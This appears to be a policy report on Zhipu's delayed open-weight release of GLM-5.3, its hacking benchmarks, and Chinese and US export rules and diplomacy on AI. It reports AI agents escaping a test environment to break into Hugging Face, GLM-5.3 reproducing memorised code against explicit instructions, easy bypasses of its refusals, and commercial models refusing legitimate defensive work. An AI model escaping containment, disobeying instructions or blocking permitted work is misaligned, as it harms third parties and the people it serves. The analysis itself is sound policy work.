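American companies sometimes give their government more access to their models than the public gets. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, with its extra filters switched off, even though Anthropic had judged the model too powerful for general release. There is no sign that the American government has similar access to unreleased Chinese models, and outsiders know little about what the Chinese labs test for themselves. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, Alex Colville blames the weak safeguards of some Chinese models partly on the chip shortage. He says researchers use the computing power they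 have to build models instead of testing them.

Companies also use their internal models to help build the next ones, and tests of released models would not detect this. To monitor this use, inspectors would need access to the internal models and to records of what the companies use them for.

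## A case: the delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. It said it would publish them in about two weeks, after security tests and work on its safeguards, because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Concordia has worked with Zhipu, so Wagner may be inclined to judge it favourably.

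Zhipu delayed only the weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's coding products and API from the first day, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

### The scores behind the delay

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. CyberGym tests the first step. The model reads source code, looks for a flaw and has to prove that the flaw is real by triggering an error. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the second step. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 gives these results:

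| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, per cent | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, per cent | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The card's description of the hacking ability as "emergent" is only half right. Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became much better at exploiting those flaws, which was a surprise.

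Much of the press coverage compared the CyberGym score with 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic offers to vetted organisations without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The difference is about ten tasks out of 1,507, and Zhipu ran each task only once, so chance could easily explain it. Baptista and Chen attribute the 83.8 per cent to Mythos, but it may be Fable's score, because the model card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If Fable's safeguards interfered with some tasks, Mythos would probably have scored higher.

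The exploit scores are easier to believe. Zhipu's ExploitBench results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are close to those of the official testers. Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Some of GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws comes from memory. The testing firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, remembered code contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular explicitly told it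 not to.

CyberGym has a similar weakness because it uses known flaws. Zhipu restricted internet access during the test and removed the projects' version histories, but neither step erases what a model learned in training. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so GLM-5.3 may have no special advantage over them. Its CyberGym score is still a poor guide to how well it would find flaws in code that was not in its training data.

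### From the launch to the public weights

During the two weeks, Zhipu gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It said that a "trusted access" programme would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It also filtered risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the weights. Zhipu acknowledged at the launch that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

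Zhipu also announced that it and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Only 53 were public at the launch, and Zhipu was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. Under a programme called Open Source Shield, it offered to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to its models for defence.

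The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). The licence lets people use, copy, retrain and sell the model, and only the largest hosting companies need to pass Zhipu's security review. Brand and Lambert note that MiniMax's licence for its M3 model goes further and also prohibits certain uses.

Anyone can download GLM-5.3 without registering, and Hugging Face lists about 442,000 downloads. Other developers have published at least 37 compressed versions. The trusted access programme therefore restricted the model's hacking functions for two weeks at most.

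KIberblick thought that outsiders couldn't judge what Zhipu had achieved in that time. Better evidence was available a month later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and has a policy of restricted access to defend, so its results alone would not be conclusive. But Irregular also asked the released model to carry out 13 simulated attacks, and it refused none.

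These tests show that Zhipu published the model while its refusals were still easy to get around. It had two weeks and outside partners, and simple attacks like these are among the first things a security tester would try. The tests don't show whether the safeguards were even weaker on 14 August.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues say the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

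OpenAI introduced its own restrictions earlier in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, says it releases its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Who can use its full hacking ability | What the developer checks | Can it withdraw access? |
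|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Vetted organisations | The organisation, before admitting it | Yes |
| OpenAI's most capable cyber models | Registered, trusted defenders | The organisation, before admitting it | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 before 28 August | Selected partners and verified users | The user's identity | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 since 28 August | Anyone with enough computing power | Only the largest hosting companies | No |

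Until Zhipu published the weights, its scheme resembled the American ones in that the developer decided who qualified and could remove users who broke the rules. A developer that can withdraw access can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after Washington blocked foreign access, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported.

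Vetting customers also does not prevent accidents inside the lab. In July, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Brockman in *The Defender's Window*, they combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials that had leaked onto the internet. Hugging Face was not involved as an OpenAI customer, and no access list would have protected it.

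### Tang's case for openness

In an internal memo, Tang Jie argued that frontier AI should stay widely available. Tang wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that Zhipu also profits from openness, and gives the standard reply that nobody can recall, patch or switch off a model once people have downloaded it.

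Tang's argument comes from open-source software, where many people read the code, somebody notices a flaw, the developers fix it and users install the new version. The first half of this process worked well with GLM-5.3. Within about two months of the release, the American and Japanese institutes, Anthropic and Irregular had all published results. Outsiders could test the model's safeguards without Zhipu's permission, and they learned more from the tests than Zhipu had told them.

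Zhipu can train a safer version after the weights are public, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Users of ordinary software want a flaw repaired because it endangers them, whereas someone who uses a model to break into other people's computers benefits from the old copy's weakness. Oversight therefore helps most before the weights are public, when the developer can still act on what the testers find.

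A release is permanent, but KIberblick argues that GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest. Even the most heavily compressed version is 217 gigabytes, and a better 467-gigabyte version would just fit on a computer costing a little over €10,000. KIberblick says anyone who can afford that could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

Escaping a commercial provider's monitoring and bans helps an attacker more than this argument implies. The model is too large for casual users to run, but criminals can rent hardware, and a well-funded group could easily afford it.

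### What a head start is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect these abilities to spread. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide, and asks whether democratic countries can turn their temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defenders. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start before other developers caught up.

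The head start was short, as GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. The best closed models had improved by then. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks in one assessment by Irregular, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in another, though the tasks were not identical. But GLM-5.3 is still a threat to a small company with an unpatched server, even if other models are better at attacking.

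Zhipu's partners had only two weeks, which is enough time to find some flaws, but maintainers must also write fixes, test them and get users to install them. At launch, 53 of the 2,436 findings were public, so most of that work probably still had to be done.

Defenders who favour open models reply that the head start often excludes the people who most need it. Much of the world's important software depends on small open-source teams, but Baptista and Chen describe the Mythos programme as a consortium of Western companies. When the US government restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) worries that defenders will turn to Chinese models if American ones are "artificially hobbled".

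Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' guardrails prevented them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. KIberblick mentions a similar case in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own project.

Both cases are good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate work, but weaker evidence for publishing the weights of each new model as soon as possible. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which is much worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. The maintainer needed a model that would answer, and a well-run scheme for verified users could have provided one. However, with published weights, unlike with such a scheme, neither a company nor a government can cut defenders off in the middle of an attack.

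### What has happened since the release

On 17 August, three days after the launch, Brockman warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that he linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it.

So many critical flaws were disclosed in October, including one in the software platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Security teams were under strain, but Lambert saw the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system was working.

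The timing fits Brockman's warning, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, and defenders with closed models were also reporting thousands of flaws. Attackers didn't need GLM-5.3 to start using AI either. In the week of its launch, before the weights were public, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that open-source AI agents had carried out an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

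The lack of a proven attack with GLM-5.3 also doesn't show that the release was harmless. A provider has records of the requests criminals make to a model it hosts, but if they run a model privately, investigators may find the damage without ever learning which model helped cause it.

### A delay without a threshold

Zhipu voluntarily delayed releasing the weights, and it chose the approximate release date before the security assessments were complete. It never published what test results would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Zhipu released GLM-5.3 because it passed the tests or because the two weeks were over.

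Setting a threshold is harder for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't rely on safeguards to last once the weights are public. A useful threshold for Zhipu would have to be based on what the model can do. For example, Zhipu could commit to withholding the weights of any model above a certain level of skill at writing exploits, at least until defenders have had a certain amount of time. This would be a much bigger commercial sacrifice than two weeks of extra testing.

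Two weeks was also not a long wait by market standards. Moonshot had sold Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, so Zhipu's safety delay was three days longer than a rival's ordinary gap. The open-ended delay of GLM-5.4's weights may prove more serious.

A slightly longer delay could have given outside testers time to assess GLM-5.3 before its release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared. At that pace, three weeks of access before the release would have been enough for an official assessment that Zhipu could still act on. This would have required only one more week of delay, but Zhipu would also have had to let a US government office examine its best model first.

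## What Chinese and US rules allow the companies to do

In August 2026, no binding Chinese rule required Zhipu to keep GLM-5.3's weights private if the model's hacking ability exceeded a set level. Seven weeks after Zhipu published the weights, the Chinese government proposed export rules that would cover some releases of this kind. In June, the US government had barred foreigners from using two closed American models, but it withdrew the order within weeks.

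### Checks before a public launch in China

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If the service could shape public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator also reviews the model before launch. A company that builds an app on another company's registered model goes through a lighter procedure.

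A 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654, describes the tests. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge applications.

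Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model that is very good at writing exploits could still pass. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't cover internal models.

The official AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is broader, but it is not binding unless regulators write its contents into rules. Its 2025 edition warned that AI could escape human control and asked developers to keep people in charge of it. It also warned that flaws in a widely used open model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can turn such a model into a malicious one.

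### What Announcement 48 already requires

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which is partly in force and partly a draft. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 23 AI technologies among them, including six that companies could not export at all and 17 that they would need a licence to export. The rest of the 40 concern medicine and solar power.

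Only the registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports already under way. This applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration is a filing and doesn't require approval, according to National Law Review (2026). ChinaTalk (2026) found no precedent for requiring registration while the catalogue is still under consultation, and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license.

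The rules don't list publishing weights as one of the cases, but an open licence gives foreigners permission to use Chinese technology. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. At least two labs have acted as though they have to register. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

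If the draft becomes law, the rules for a restricted model will depend on how it reaches foreign users. The ministry set out the main cases in its answers, and *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), on the technology site IT之家, reprints those answers in full.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | No export licence |
| "Lightweight" version on the user's own device | No export licence; the term has no definition yet |
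| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| First open release of the weights | Licence, normally automatic |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| Weights already public | No export licence |

### How the three tests combine

The draft would require a licence for the core technology of the most advanced models, including the weights, source code, architecture, methods for faster training, and key checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). It would cover a model if its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten when it is exported.

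Published accounts differ on whether meeting one of these tests is enough. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), described models trained on "important data" *and* containing at least 2 trillion parameters. On that reading, a lab could avoid the size test by not using such data. Lawyers who went through the draft entry by entry disagree. National Law Review says any one of the three tests is enough, Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treat them as alternatives, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) joins them with "or".

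The confusion probably comes from a neighbouring entry, which covers models trained on important data, meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. That entry exempts a model if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the exemption doesn't release a model from the tests of compute, size and rank. A model with 2 trillion parameters is therefore covered whatever its training data.

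The compute test doesn't yet catch any Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. American chip controls are part of the reason, and the design of the models is another. A common approximation for the compute C needed for a model's main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Zhipu would have to train it on about 930 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times what DeepSeek reported for V4. The size test counts all the parameters, so it covers large models of this type that the compute test misses. But labs choose how many parameters to use, and ChinaTalk points out that they could stay just below 2 trillion.

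### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold. Its weights would need no licence because Moonshot published them in July. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner K3's unpublished checkpoints or training code.

GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, little more than a third of the threshold, and no Chinese model meets the compute test, so the draft could cover GLM-5.3 only because of its rank. The draft accepts public rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers and large platforms, without naming any. These rankings can measure overall performance, particular skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else.

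GLM-5.3 qualifies on at least one list. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE ranked it third among Chinese models in November, and names at least 14 Chinese models among the 19 tested. At most five foreign models can have ranked above it, so it placed eighth at worst. A place in the top eight of 19 is not much of an achievement, but nothing in the published accounts of the draft excludes such a short list.

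Zhipu's cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the stronger claim to meet a test based on use. It was the second most used model on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸大模型用量 連24周稱冠*. All of the top five were Chinese. Such a test can therefore cover a small, cheap model while missing a more capable one that fewer people can afford. The weights of both GLM models are already public, so the ranking matters mainly for their successors.

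Ranking a model at the moment of export gives labs an incentive to publish the weights on launch day, when the model may not have a ranking yet. A lab that sells access first, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, gives testers time to rank the model. Read literally, the test would burden a developer that delays the weights for safety work more than one that publishes them immediately.

### Since the draft appeared

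The comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the licensing rules as a proposal. Registration is therefore still the only part of Announcement 48 in force.

The labs are already limiting what they release, though the export ban is still a draft. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in mid-November that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had launched its newest Qwen flagship without the weights. The companies had other reasons to be careful. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said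 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and in early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. The draft may have contributed to the companies' decisions, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused them.

Reducing an open model's skill at a task is a more durable protection than training the model to refuse, because restoring the skill takes good training data and more computing power than removing refusals does. The protection depends on how thoroughly the labs removed the skill.

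The draft could also push labs to release models sooner. Public weights would need no licence, so a company with a large new model has a reason to release it before the catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk expects some labs to feel this pressure. GLM-5.5, which Zhipu expects to launch in December, would be the company's first model to pass the size threshold. If Zhipu publishes it before the final rules, it has to register but needs no licence under the new entry, whereas it may need one if it first spends another two months testing the safeguards.

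Registration probably doesn't explain why Zhipu has held back the weights of GLM-5.4, since DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their own registrations within a week of the announcement.

### A safety measure or a source of leverage

The Commerce Ministry presents the draft export controls as a safety measure. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson said that AI able to write and alter malicious code by itself could help attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The spokesperson also said the restrictions would keep AI under human control.

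The entry on malicious code supports this reading. It bans exports of technology that meets certain thresholds and could attack such systems, with no automatic licence. Colville lists escaping sandboxes and self-replication among the abilities it covers, and both are standard concerns in research on loss of control. If officials apply the entry to general-purpose models, Chinese labs will be barred from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, a limit Zhipu did not have in August. But it is unclear whether a general-purpose model that can write good exploits counts as malicious-code technology.

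Most of the other AI entries cover subjects such as the design of AI and memory chips, the software that links clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and translation of China's minority languages, which have little to do with accidents or misuse. Some restrict tools that make AI safer, including highly accurate deepfake detectors and systems that find software flaws. A model can also need a licence because it ranks in the top ten for safety, which makes sense only if the government regards safe models as a valuable technology.

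State media have been open about this purpose. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say the catalogue is needed to keep core technologies from flowing abroad. HK01's commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) calls the listed technologies China's family assets and describes the controls as leverage against American chip restrictions. Beijing had already added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought it. The new registration rule would likewise help officials block a sale such as Meta's purchase of the agent startup Manus, which the government had to undo through an investment review.

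The draft gives open releases automatic licences but makes a company seek an ordinary one to install the same model for a single known customer abroad. Neither fear of misuse nor fear of losing technology explains this well, because a government worried mainly about either would be strictest about putting weights online for everyone. Beijing seems to want Chinese models to spread, while keeping the power to intervene.

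How much power the ministry keeps depends on how the automatic licence works. The ministry says exporters will be able to proceed almost as soon as they report. Colville notes that no procedure exists yet for technology, and that automatic licences to import goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but says they could later use the same system to delay or block one. In 2025 the ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary licences slowly.

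The vague wording adds to that power, because a company that can't tell whether it needs permission has a good reason to ask informally first. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might need a licence under the new rules, because the draft covers methods for accelerating top-ten models and DeepInfer supports the most used model on OpenRouter.

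ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property was itself a matter of national security, so officials may not see two separate purposes here. The difference still matters in practice, because foreign governments have some reason to support a ban on exporting AI that attacks power grids but none to support controls on chip design or solar panels. Overall, the draft looks more like technology policy than safety policy, though it includes one serious safety measure.

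### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but authorised access for specific trusted partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order novel because it controls the model itself, where earlier rules dealt with weights or source code, and because it treats giving someone access to a model as an export.

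Under this theory, a company can export a model that never leaves an American data centre. If a programmer in Singapore sends Fable 5 a question, the department would count that access as an export, even though the programmer receives only the answer. Mayer Brown connects the order with a power to control items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied well beyond those countries, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether.

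The ban was soon withdrawn. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心), listed the ban on 22 June and its withdrawal on 6 July. The department may still hold the legal theory behind the order, and it doesn't need a court's agreement to try again.

### Controls on chips

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. These controls restrict Chinese labs' computing power but don't limit what they may publish.

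US export policy has not moved steadily in one direction. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (March 2026) describes a two-part approach in which Washington reviews advanced chip exports in tiers while promoting complete packages of American AI technology abroad. In June, the Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List. An August bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心) listed the department's report on 2025, which described tighter licensing of exports to China. In November, Tom's Hardware was still discussing stricter chip rules as a future threat to Chinese labs.

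Chip controls also weaken rules that depend on training compute. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP appeared first in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, then in a January 2025 export rule that the Trump administration rescinded that May, and now in Beijing's draft. As long as Chinese labs are short of chips, they can use far less compute than that and still build models that worry security officials.

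### California and the European Union

California uses the same threshold in SB 53, the main American law that regulates frontier models. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

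Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they assess catastrophic risk, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They have to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Chinese rules for public services don't cover internal use. SB 53 doesn't require approval before a release or forbid open weights.

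Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, so American labs' duties to document catastrophic risks come mostly from California law. Its compute threshold currently exempts every Chinese lab, including those that sell to Californians.

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest Chinese models are above the European threshold but below California's, so the EU can require safety work from Chinese labs that California cannot.

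### What the labs can publish and share

China's draft and the US order from June treat access in opposite ways. Under the draft, a foreigner may use a restricted Chinese model through an API, but the developer needs a licence to send the weights abroad. The US order treated API access as an export. American export rules generally don't apply to technology that is already public, and the rescinded 2025 rule also didn't cover published weights. As a result, for a few weeks a foreign company could download OpenAI's gpt-oss but couldn't pay to use Fable 5.

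No general American rule stops OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing the weights of their best models. The law mostly affects their safety documents, which SB 53 now requires, though both companies published them well before it took effect. Chinese labs submit test results to a regulator, but the rules described here don't prevent the labs from publishing more.

Beijing's draft would make some safety research harder to share because it would require a licence for training checkpoints from covered models, which such research sometimes needs. The draft offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. The ministry has promised even easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it has not yet said who would qualify or how long approval would take.

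Testing before release is simpler. Under the draft, Zhipu could let a foreign institute test an unreleased model through an API without an export licence, even if the model had 3 trillion parameters. Testers would see its answers and could try to get around its safeguards. To have it retrained, they would need Zhipu to do the work or obtain a licence to send them the files.

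## What the record of US–China safety cooperation shows

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials said the two presidents had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. No agreement between the two countries limits what a company may train or release.

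### Three summits in 2026

The US and Chinese governments had little earlier cooperation to build on. Their diplomats had held one official meeting about AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Summit | Outcome on AI | Still unclear in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Discussion of an AI safety protocol | Whether the protocol survives as a separate plan |
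| Washington, 23–25 September | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers, whether the November exchange took place |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI; US officials report an understanding on military AI | How the military understanding would work |

The May summit produced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment but nothing comparable for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Anthropic's limited release of Mythos helped put AI risk on the agenda. Beijing at first suspected the limited release was hype or an excuse to shut China out, but then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from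 Chinese defenders, leaving Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed.

The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Each government issued its own list of outcomes, and the two lists nearly match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the next exchange on AI "in" November, while the White House version, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), puts it "by" November. This was the "next" exchange because the two countries' trade negotiators had already discussed AI a few days before the summit.

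According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese list refers to AI throughout. The difference could cause trouble later, because a channel for "SI incidents" might cover any accident with an AI agent, or only accidents with the most advanced systems.

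In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described that part of the meeting on CNBC the next day.

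Bessent gave two versions of the understanding in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. If an officer ordered an attack and software then picked every target, that would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

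Trump was even vaguer. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Both governments seem to accept human control as a principle, but only the American one appears to have publicly applied it to warfare.

There has been little sign of progress since. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report from December, says the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen. The presidents' conversation may have counted as the November exchange. They plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

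### Scientists, companies and new organisations

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. In March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed a set of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the proposal. Zhipu is now on course to test that red line with Tang's plan for self-training models, as Anthropic and OpenAI are with their own plans.

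Chinese scientists also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel for its first full edition, published in January 2025. The review gives negotiators a shared description of the dangers, but it does not bind any government or company.

Zhipu has taken part in safety cooperation more visibly than other Chinese labs. It signed the Seoul commitments and worked with Concordia AI, while staff from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent helped with the World Internet Conference's November report. The heads of the American labs OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But taking part is weak evidence of restraint, since Zhipu has been slow to keep its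 Seoul commitments.

The China AI Safety and Development Association can send a delegation to international talks, but the people who test models work at places like the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. An American official who wants to compare test results would need to reach those testers.

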